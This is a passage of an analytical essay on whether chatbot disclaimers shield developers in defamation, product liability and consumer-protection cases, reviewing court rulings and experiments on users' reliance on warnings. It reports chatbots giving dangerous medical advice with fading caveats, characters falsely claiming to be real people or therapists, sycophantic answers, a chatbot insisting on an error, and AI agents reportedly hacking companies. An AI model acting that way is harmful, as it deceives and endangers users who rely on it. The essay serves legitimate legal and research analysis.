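| Case | What the claimant wanted | Argument about warnings or checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, AI Overviews | Order to stop | Users know AI errs and can check the links | Order granted |
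| Aachen, AI Mode | Order to stop | No argument about a displayed warning reported | Order granted |
| Hamburg, Grok | Order to stop | None reported | Order granted |
| Hamm, clinic's chatbot | Order to stop and €260 in costs | Consumers know chatbots err and would read the profiles | Order granted |
| Berlin, perfume dupes | Order to stop | No accuracy warning, but users know the content comes from other websites | Order refused |
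| *Moffatt*, Air Canada | Damages | The correct page was one click away | C$650.88 awarded |
| Hangzhou, university campus | Damages | The company displayed warnings and used common technical measures | Claim dismissed |

The Munich and Hangzhou cases differ partly because the claimants wanted different things. The Hangzhou court had to decide whether the company was at fault, so its warnings were relevant as evidence of care. Fault did not matter in Munich. The publishers there had not agreed to Google's terms, so no exclusion of liability could bind them. Google could have used a warning only to argue that readers would not take the overview as a statement of fact.

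German law does require fault when someone claims damages for injury to reputation. If the publishers had sued for lost sales, Google could have argued, with a better chance of success, that it took care by warning users. The German orders therefore don't show that disclaimers would be useless against a German damages claim. Similarly, *Walters* doesn't show that an American company can ignore a specific complaint.

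Walters would have had an easier case under the German rules for court orders. He would not have had to prove actual malice, and his admission that he had suffered no harm would have mattered much less. But an order would have gained him little, since the error did not recur when he and Riehl entered the same prompts the next day.

An order to stop is cheaper and faster to obtain than damages, so more victims can use it. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because it covers particular statements and the developer pays only legal fees for the first falsehood. Take an invented example in which 20 people hold orders against a developer, and each banned statement has a 50% chance of reappearing once within a year. If each reappearance drew the maximum German fine of €250,000, the developer would expect to pay €2.5 million. A better model that halved the chance of reappearance would save €1.25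 million. A filter that cut it to 2% would save €2.4 million, and would probably cost far less to build. A developer under such orders might therefore add filters before it improves the model, as the clinic in Hamm did.

Filters are less attractive if the AI keeps rephrasing the accusation. The doctor in Aachen needed a ban on three versions of the text, and similar answers had appeared when he changed the search terms. A developer may then find it easier to fix the confusion between two people than to block every wording of the accusation.

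### The reader each court had in mind

The claimants in Munich and Berlin both wanted an order, so the remedy cannot explain why the two courts disagreed. Trade mark law explains some of the disagreement, but the courts also described different kinds of reader. The Berlin court's user is attentive, notices the links, and understands that the AI summarises other websites. The Munich court's user is in a hurry, reads a complete answer and moves on. The Hamm court's consumer trusts a machine more than a person. Cason, in Georgia, considered a reader with Riehl's own experience of ChatGPT's errors.

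How useful a disclaimer is depends largely on which reader the court has in mind. The attentive user in Berlin does not need it. It added little for Riehl, who had seen it repeatedly and had other reasons for doubt. It could help the hurried reader, but only if it is close enough to the answer that they see it before they move on. For the trusting consumer, it would have to overcome a belief that computers rarely make mistakes.

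These are claims about how people behave, and the German courts tested none of them against data. The judges in Hamm believed they could decide how consumers would understand the chatbot's answers because they were consumers too.

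## Warnings in product liability and consumer claims

In a defamation claim, the court must decide how a reader would understand the words. The reader's understanding matters less when a chatbot's answer injures the person who asked, because taking a wrong dose does the same harm to someone who half doubted the answer. In a product liability claim, the court considers whether the product was reasonably safe, so a warning helps the developer only to the extent that it made the product safer.

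### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

American courts once gave warnings more weight. The Second Restatement of Torts (1965) let a seller assume that users would read and heed a warning, and treated a product as free of defects if it was safe for those who did. The incentive argument depends on this mistake about users.

The American Law Institute abandoned this position in its 1998 Third Restatement on product liability. Under section 2, comment l, a company that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it. This is because warnings don't reach some users, and others don't pay attention or have too little reason to comply. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

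Under Section 18, a contractual disclaimer or limit on liability does not bar or reduce a valid claim for personal injury from a new product. OpenAI's $100 liability cap for free users would not limit such a claim if ChatGPT counts as a product. The rule does not help a user who has only lost money, for instance by following bad tax advice. Courts generally leave such losses to contract law, where these clauses are often effective.

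The Restatement does not bind the states, and their tests for design defects differ. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's test and kept an older one based on what an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets claimants use either that test or a comparison of the design's risks and benefits. A blanket disclaimer could help a developer under the consumer test, since people who are told every day that a chatbot can make mistakes arguably expect some. OpenAI made a similar argument in Georgia about the reasonable reader. A disclaimer would help much less under California's risk-benefit test, because once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A rule like that might have helped Walters, who lost in Georgia partly because he had no expert.

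### A wrong dose beneath a general warning

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine he can take. The official limit is 10 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 100. The usual warning that the chatbot can make mistakes appears under the text box. The man takes 100 milligrams and ends up in hospital.

He could claim that the warning was defective because it mentioned neither doses nor injury and was the same for medicines as for film trivia. The developer's best reply on causation is that, if he never read the line, better wording in the same place would not have prevented his injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot app, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a claimant's failure to read a warning label defeats this kind of claim. Awkwardly, users' habit of ignoring warnings then protects a company that wrote a poor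 one. Many courts make an exception when the claimant objects that the warning was too small or badly placed to notice.

He could also claim that the design was defective, which usually requires him to identify a better one. Suppose the chatbot receives a million dosage questions a year and, without any warning, its wrong answers would injure 200 people at a cost of $50,000 each. The warning under the text box persuades one in ten of them to check, so 180 injuries remain. For $2 million a year, the developer could make the system look up every dose in an official database, which would prevent 90% of the remaining injuries. The developer could instead make the chatbot refuse all dosage questions, at almost no cost to itself, but users would then lose a million answers worth perhaps $20 each.

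| Design | Developer's cost | Harm left | Value of lost answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | $0 | $9m | $0 | $9m |
| Warning and lookup | $2m | $0.9m | $0 | $2.9m |
| Refusal | $0 | $0 | $20m | $20m |

On these numbers, the developer should have built the lookup, and its warning does not excuse the failure to do so. The warning prevents 10% of the injuries. It would have to prevent about 78% by itself to make the lookup unnecessary, because the lookup would then prevent less than $2 million of harm. A court would have no reason to require the chatbot to refuse to answer, which partly answers Tone's worry that liability would make chatbots withhold useful information.

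The developer can still use the ignored warning to reduce what it pays. In most states, a jury cuts the damages by the user's share of the blame. If that share is 30% and a third of the injured people sue and win, the developer expects to pay $2.1 million instead of $3 million. The lookup would save 90% of either amount, which is $2.7 million without the reduction and $1.89 million with it. Because the lookup costs $2 million, the warning can make the safer design unprofitable even if it never defeats a claim.

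Claimants have begun to allege both defective design and failure to warn. The family in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, a California case, makes both claims over ChatGPT's dosing recommendations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

These claimants' main obstacle is that American courts generally do not treat ideas and information as products. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), about readers of the mushroom guide who needed liver transplants. Midpage's case summary of *In re Social Media Adolescent* cites it for the rule that ideas and expression are not products.

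The appeals court in *Winter* reasoned that product liability law had developed for tangible things, so a book's paper and binding are a product but its contents are not. The judges accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. They compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

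In *Winter*, the injured readers argued that Putnam should at least have warned them that it had not checked the text and could not guarantee its accuracy, which is close to a blanket disclaimer. The court said this warning was unnecessary because a publisher does not guarantee accuracy. If judges applied *Winter* in full to chatbots, developers would escape this kind of liability with or without a disclaimer, so adding one would not weaken any incentive from product law.

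There are good reasons not to apply the Putnam ruling in full to chatbots. Putnam had not written the guide, and the court did not want to make publishers check every author's facts. A chatbot's answer has no separate author, and the developer built the system that composed it. A dose calculated for one user's age and weight also looks more like an instrument reading than a chapter in a book. However, the user is hurt only by believing what they read, as were the mushroom pickers who relied on the guide.

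*Garcia* is the best-known attempt to get around the obstacle. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and other personas, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google. Her claims centred on dependence, sexual conversations with a child and the lack of safeguards for minors, rather than on factual error.

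Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She accepted the same doctrine as *Winter*, though she cited other cases for it. Garcia could bring product claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Conway relied partly on a Florida case against the taxi company Lyft, in which a man hit by a driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. That court had treated the app as a product because the man's claim did not depend on any idea in it.

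A wrong dose is harder to separate from the design in this way, because the information itself causes the harm. But Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, this would also cover the wrong dose, since the chatbot could give it only because the developer had left out a check. A narrower reading would require the design feature to be harmful for a reason unrelated to whether the words are true, as a missing age check is. Someone injured by false output needs the broad reading, and Conway had no reason to choose between the two.

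In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers announced that the language model is a product and that the constitution does not protect its output as speech, but Conway had written only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. Goldman was more doubtful about the whole category of lawsuits, and suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

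Character.AI's app reminded users that everything its characters said was made up, but Conway did not mention this disclaimer in her ruling. She did discuss warnings when the defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged a habit of reading them. Conway knew of no authority that required such an allegation, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

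Conway also let a claim for deceptive practices continue, because some characters allegedly claimed to be real people and others to be licensed therapists. A reminder that the characters are fictional is of little use if a character then denies it. Similarly, ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not open his link, then withdrew the warning.

That argument was never tested, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. No American court is known to have decided whether a blanket disclaimer defeats a product liability claim over a chatbot's false answer.

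### The pastor's claim over medical advice

Scott Winters, a pastor, brought a case in San Francisco on 21 July 2026 that is much closer to the question. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes it as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, though the overdose case in California involves much the same complaint.

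Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's caveats to Winters faded. In October 2024 he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 it interpreted a prostate test for him without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. It later gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements, told him when to take a prescription drug, and endorsed a combination of two antidepressants with little warning about side effects.

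When a user began to have severe dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT told him he had a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. On 13 July he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lung arteries. His doctors blamed a lack of movement and doubted ChatGPT's diagnosis.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's general warning during this time was a "small, meager label" that read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him fewer specific warnings as he used it more and asked it for more personal advice. They do not suggest that the general warning ever went away. They overstate the decline when they write that the specific warnings disappeared, since by their own account ChatGPT still mentioned a neurologist in June 2025 and suggested that medication could help "with a skilled provider".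 But even a decline would matter, because a specific warning is most useful to a person who has come to rely on the chatbot, as Winters allegedly had.

His warning claim may be weaker than his design claim. He has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did, but he told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital. OpenAI can argue that a man who ignored them would have ignored a larger warning too. That argument would hurt OpenAI on the design claim, however, because if no warning could have changed what he did, only a different design could have prevented the injury.

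The lawyers propose that ChatGPT end conversations in medical emergencies and refuse to diagnose or prescribe. They point out that OpenAI's systems already block requests for copyrighted song lyrics. So OpenAI can block a category of requests, but recognising a song is far easier than telling a harmless dizzy spell from a dangerous one. Refusing every question about diagnosis would avoid this difficulty, but users would lose a lot of useful information.

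The parties will also dispute causation. Winters was in the recliner largely because he was too dizzy to walk, and his doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the advice to stay away from the hospital, where someone could have found the clots, was probably worse than the advice to rest.

Some of the complaint fits the case badly. Its argument about what an ordinary consumer would expect concerns delusions and conspiracy theories rather than wrong medical answers. The lawyers also cite research in which ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, six months after the embolism, so the result is at best indirect evidence about the model Winters used.

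OpenAI responded with a kind of disclaimer. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports that its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should ever use it in place of professional care. This is much clearer than the line under the text box, and Winters can fairly ask why OpenAI didn't put it there instead.

The complaint also describes a change to OpenAI's usage policies in October 2025, three months after the embolism, which prohibited users from getting personalised medical advice from ChatGPT without a licensed professional. Such a rule takes almost no effort to adopt and moves responsibility to the user. His lawyers say OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for medical advice every week. If many of them are breaking the rule and ChatGPT answers them anyway, the rule is poor evidence that OpenAI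 took care to protect them.

### Misleading marketing and small print

Winters also claims that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT's reliability. Such a claim is about the difference between what a company promises and what it sells. The US Federal Trade Commission has held since 1983 that a business deceives consumers if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The Commission looks at the overall impression the business gives, and small print may not correct a misleading main statement. Many states follow similar principles.

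Two cases from the federal appeals court that covers California show when a company can rely on text elsewhere on a package to clarify the front. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), Gerber had put pictures of fruit on the front of a children's snack that contained none of the fruits shown. The court held that shoppers did not have to check the ingredient list on the side for the truth. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the court found the front label of a shampoo called "Nature Fusion" ambiguous and let the company rely on the back label to clarify it.

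A developer will therefore want its advertising to count as ambiguous. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, argues that OpenAI's advertising is misleading. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnose mechanical problems and manage a user's healthcare. It alleges that the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT "can be wrong, can make mistakes", and it quotes Sam Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

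OpenAI could dismiss Altman's phrase as puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague to take literally. The farm advertisement is more specific, but it shows only that ChatGPT can help a farmer, which is true even if it sometimes errs. ICLE's view that a company may advertise a chatbot as useful while disclosing its mistakes fits this kind of advertisement well, but fits healthcare less well. Someone who sees ChatGPT recommended for managing their health may reasonably infer that somebody has checked whether it is good enough for that, and a warning that it can make mistakes does not correct the inference.

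Florida's evidence of unreliability is uneven. Florida cites an international study in which around 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had errors, but the study covered several companies' products. It also cites research in which people who used AI to identify a medical condition did no better than people who did not. This suggests that the chatbots failed to help, not that they made anyone worse off, but it is still relevant to deception because the advertisements promised help.

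The state adds that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm. A blanket disclaimer might help OpenAI most against this claim, because the company could reply that the disclaimer tells consumers how to avoid the harm. But checking an answer about a symptom usually means seeing a doctor, and many people ask ChatGPT to find out whether they need to see one.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and court orders. If Florida won its deception claim, OpenAI could either make ChatGPT as accurate as advertised or tone down its advertisements and include the warning in them. Changing the advertisements would be cheaper unless it drove away many customers. So consumer law gives a developer a reason to improve accuracy mainly when the developer wants to keep advertising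 its product as accurate.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested the product adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states could argue that a general warning that mentions only "mistakes" does not disclose the risk of injury.

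Factual reliability is a small part of these cases. The states focus mostly on harm to teenagers, encouragement of suicide and violence, and AI agents that hacked into other companies. OpenAI's reply, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes at length, also concentrates on children. In it, the company cites its "industry-leading age-specific protections", concedes that "no system can be perfect" and asks for rules that cover the whole industry, but does not defend the accuracy of ChatGPT's medical answers. No court is known to have ruled yet, in these cases or in Florida's, on whether the disclaimer under the chat box corrects the impression OpenAI's marketing gives.

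### Terms that send a dispute to arbitration

Many users' claims will never reach such a ruling because the terms of use require private arbitration. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued in Maryland in 2023 because Microsoft's Bing search engine had mixed up his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. In October 2024 the federal court sent the claim to arbitration under Microsoft's terms, without deciding what effect the company's warnings had.

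Battle's claim was for defamation, and most people whom a chatbot defames can't be forced into arbitration because they haven't agreed to any terms. But Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user of its services. As more people open accounts with the big developers, fewer victims will have no agreement with them. Arbitration clauses also matter for injured users such as Winters, who had a paid ChatGPT subscription, because OpenAI's American consumer terms include one too.

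An arbitration clause can reduce what a developer expects to pay in claims, even if courts would give its accuracy disclaimer no weight. An arbitrator might also give the disclaimer no weight, but the decision would usually be private and would not bind anyone else. Arbitration clauses also commonly stop users from combining small claims into one large lawsuit, and few people will pursue a $200 loss alone.

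The terms do not bind every plaintiff. A minor can generally repudiate a contract, and Garcia repudiated any agreement her son had made with Character.AI. States are not parties to the terms, and the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a private arbitration agreement did not prevent a federal agency from suing in court. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to move the attorneys general's cases to arbitration, so those cases are more likely than most users' claims to produce a public ruling on its warnings.

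## Whether users notice and heed the warnings

Any public ruling on OpenAI's warnings will have to make assumptions about the people who read them. For a warning to prevent harm, users have to see it, understand that it applies to the answer in front of them, and doubt that answer enough to reject it if it is wrong. Ideally, they also keep using the answers that are right. Someone can sincerely tell a researcher that they distrust chatbots and still follow a chatbot's advice.

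*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people who used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or looking up a symptom. Nearly all the studies measured how much participants relied on the AI, but the review lists only two that examined whether participants doubted the answer. General warnings are among the easiest measures for a business to add, but they had "the weakest and most mixed effects".

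### Seeing and understanding the warning

Researchers know least about whether people see the warning, because most experiments put it where participants can hardly miss it. This makes warnings look more effective than they would be in ordinary use. An experimenter can keep a page on the screen for a minimum time, whereas Google, according to the Irish Examiner, showed its health warning only to people who pressed "Show more".

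*The Transparency Trap* is one of the few studies to vary where the warning appeared. Its 52 participants gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the bold version an average of 3.40 and the small one 3.23. The differences between positions were not statistically significant.

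The study's ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced participants probably don't mean much, because even participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12. The claim in the paper's title, that disclaimers create overconfidence, rests largely on a few written comments from people who found the warning honest. The study is too weak to show that warnings backfire or that their position doesn't matter. Participants trusted the paragraphs about AI slightly less than those about finance or medicine.

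There is better evidence that many people understand the general message. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* surveyed students in Saudi Arabia and found that 75% accepted that language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust it blindly. These students are better informed than most users, and they were reporting on their own caution. Even so, the result suggests that the court in Hamm challenged the stronger half of the clinic's argument, since many consumers may well know that chatbots make mistakes. That knowledge does not mean they check the answers.

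Lawyers should know about the risk of AI fabrications, and they have strong professional reasons to check for them. Yet a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 cases worldwide by 14 May 2026 in which fabrications had reached legal proceedings. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for failing to verify AI output and have not excused the fabrications as software errors. The database cannot show how often warnings work, because nobody counts the lawyers who looked up an invented case and deleted it. It does show that some people fail to check even when their careers may depend on it. Because these penalties fell on lawyers, they gave developers no direct reason to reduce fabrication.

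### Experiments with ChatGPT's own warning

Two experiments tested the disclaimer OpenAI used, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Neither found that it changed what people did with the output.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, each student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning displayed prominently. Students in that group changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

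This is weaker evidence of failure than the title suggests. The warning had little reliance to reduce, because the students averaged only 0.15 on a scale where 0 means ignoring an adviser and 1 means adopting the advice completely. That is half the usual figure in such experiments. The results were also too imprecise to rule out that the warning cut the odds of a changed diagnosis by more than half, or that it more than doubled them. Most importantly, both diagnoses fitted each case, so the trial could not show whether a warning helps students reject wrong advice.

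In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 American adults into six groups. Most groups read a misleading, one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. One group read ChatGPT's warning after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

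The article shifted readers' opinions, and the warning did not significantly change that effect. The data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect on opinions as if it had one. The researchers also found no significant effect of the warning on trust, but the evidence was too weak to rule one out.

Before reading the article, another group read a much longer warning, a 174-word explanation of why AI output can be biased or false. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no explanation. In a second experiment with 620 adults, a longer explanation again reduced trust without significantly reducing the article's influence. A correction did reduce that influence, by about a third of a standard deviation. It told readers that a fact-check had found arguments in the article misleading and its evidence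 largely incorrect. When the researchers combined the correction with the explanation, they could not distinguish these readers from people who had never read the misleading arguments.

Such a correction is very different from a disclaimer, because its writer must know which statements are false. A developer that knew this would do better to change the answer. The experiment also concerned opinions about economic policy, which may respond differently from beliefs about a drug dose.

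Still, people can be influenced by statements they distrust, and this matters for defamation. A court may hear a witness testify that they do not trust chatbots and conclude that the accusation did no harm. Spearing's readers could have wrongly claimed that an article they distrusted had not influenced them. Similarly, Riehl distrusted ChatGPT but still suspected Walters.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap with chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI changed neither users' opinion of it nor how far they followed its advice. Labels that described the flattery and its effects changed users' opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably weaken its influence. One explanation the paper offers is that people readily believe a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.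 If so, users may agree that chatbots mislead people but feel no need to check the answers they get themselves.

### Reminders inside the answer

General warnings have had some success when they were part of the answer. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, all advice ended with the same sentence, which told participants to verify the advice because the model might not know their full context.

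The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. In the estimation task, advice counts as bad if it was no more accurate than the participant's own first estimate, and as adopted if the participant moved almost all the way to it.

| What participants did | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on logic questions | 56% | 44% |
| Followed right advice on logic questions | 66% | 71% |
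| Adopted bad advice on estimates | 32% | 21% |
| Adopted good advice on estimates | 47% | 39% |

On the logic questions, participants who saw the reminder followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the right advice, and the ratio between the two improved significantly. But the fall in wrong advice followed, from 56% to 44%, was only borderline significant by itself, and the researchers made so many comparisons that a few would probably look significant by chance. On the estimates, participants who saw the reminder adopted significantly less of the bad advice. They also seemed to adopt less of the good advice, although that difference could be chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers in either task.

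Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which makes it easy to overlook the right answers people missed because of the reminder. If a chatbot were right in 95% of its disagreements with users, and people reacted to the reminder as they did on the estimates, then in 1,000 disagreements the reminder would stop users from adopting between five and six wrong answers and about 76 right ones. It would be worth having only if adopting a wrong answer did at least about 14 times as much harm as missing a right one. That may be true of drug doses and is unlikely to be true of film trivia, but a blanket disclaimer covers both. The trade-off gets worse as models become more accurate, because the reminder then prevents fewer errors and leads users to miss more right answers.

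A patient who took a wrong dose can sue, but liability does not correct for the harm done when a warning leads a patient to ignore a correct answer, because that patient will probably never learn of the harm.

People already have trouble using correct answers from language models. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public tried to identify medical conditions in written scenarios. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a group using their ordinary resources. Making these people more suspicious of every answer would probably not have helped them.

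The other large test of a reminder was in a university course on databases. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that 199 of them completed. The tutor gave poor help with the first question, which the researchers had not planned, and students' marks fell on average after they consulted it. The average drop, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.05 for students whose tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy and 0.14 for the others. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

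These students had a real assignment and could consult the tutor freely, so the result is better evidence about normal use than one from a paid online test. Their marks fell, but as a group they became more confident in their answers. No student mentioned the disclaimer in their comments, and many wanted a more reliable tutor or an easier way to verify what it told them. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes in an exam.

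| Experiment | Warning | Stated trust | Reliance on false or misleading output | Use of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT's line | Not reported | Not tested, since both diagnoses fitted | Not tested |
| Spearing and colleagues | ChatGPT's line | No significant change | No significant change | Not tested |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Reminder in the answer | No significant change in perceived accuracy | Fell, borderline | No significant change |
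| Bo and colleagues, estimates | Reminder in the answer | No significant change in perceived accuracy | Fell on the strictest measure | May have fallen |
| Bo and colleagues, classroom | Reminder in the answer | No significant change | Probably fell, borderline | Not separated |

The reminders may have worked better than ChatGPT's line because they were part of the answer and written in the chatbot's voice. But the tasks also differed. People can find the flaw in bad advice on a logic question by working through it, while many of Spearing's readers probably did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. An experiment could separate these explanations by placing the same sentence either in the answer or under the chat box and keeping everything else the same.

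### How much legal credit such a warning deserves

With the reminder, participants followed about a fifth less of the wrong advice on the logic questions. If that effect held everywhere, a similar warning might reduce the harm from each falsehood by a fifth. In the example of a wrong drug dose, that would fall far short of the roughly 78% of injuries a warning had to prevent by itself before a safer design became unnecessary.

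The earlier model of the developer's choice shows how much credit in court such a warning would justify. Suppose a developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm its falsehoods cause. Without a warning, accuracy spending and harm together cost society $24 million. A warning that makes each falsehood a fifth less harmful lowers this total to about $21.4 million if the developer still expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, even though it spends slightly less on accuracy.

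If courts reduce the developer's share because of the warning, some of this gain is lost. If the share falls below about 18%, all of the gain is lost, and society would have been better off with no warning. If the share fell by half, the total cost would be about $27.5 million. ChatGPT's warning seemed not to change behaviour in Spearing's experiment, and a warning that doesn't change behaviour shouldn't reduce the developer's share.

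### Repeated use

Participants in the test with logic questions and jars saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, while a regular ChatGPT user may see its warning every day for years. Bo and colleagues expected their fixed reminder to lose its effect with long use, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and thought it would work best for new or occasional users. The classroom researchers had the same worry. Neither team followed people for long enough to measure habituation, so it is a plausible prediction from research on other warnings but has not yet been established for chatbots.

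Even if a warning no longer works, users could learn from experience which chatbots to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

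When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they adjusted well. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong only 21%. Without that feedback, they did not adjust. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The assistants had been instructed to argue for a position, which may be more persuasive than an ordinary fabrication, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. The experiments also did not test a disclaimer. But they suggest that users will not learn from errors they never discover, and a blanket disclaimer does not help users discover them. This also weakens the argument that customers will punish inaccurate products. Programmers find out quickly when code does not run, but users in many other fields may get no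 such feedback.

AI errors can mislead even trained users. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions some of them received. Those doctors reasoned significantly worse about the diagnoses than the doctors who received error-free suggestions. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether it helped. But if errors still mislead doctors after 20 hours of teaching, a one-line disclaimer seems unlikely to do much.

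### Questions and objections in real conversations

Outside experiments, users question chatbots fairly often. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to provide for research. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

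That figure is a poor measure of how often people verify answers. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the question goes back to the system that may have made the error. In the Hangzhou case, the chatbot responded to an objection by insisting that it was right. Someone who looked up the answer elsewhere and continued the conversation without mentioning it counts as having accepted the answer. The data also exclude people who read an answer and left without replying.

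Users questioned or disputed answers more often when the answers contained a disclaimer or suggested verification. Suggesting verification was associated with an increase of a little under a quarter in the chance of each response relative to acceptance. Expressions of uncertainty had a smaller association, about 10% for questioning and 4% for disputing. Biswas and Lin do not claim that the wording caused these reactions. A chatbot may hedge when its answer is shaky or the subject is risky, and users might have questioned such answers anyway. The permanent notice under a chat box is even harder to study this way because it appears with every answer, whether users accept or dispute it.

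How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were most common when people wanted technical help and much less common when they wanted help with writing. The average, a little more than a quarter of answers checked, may therefore not describe a typical user, and a court that assumes it does will misjudge most users.

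### Health advice

Warnings ought to have the most effect on health questions, where people have the most to lose. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 invented exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Depending on the exchange, between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion when the answer included a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% when it didn't.

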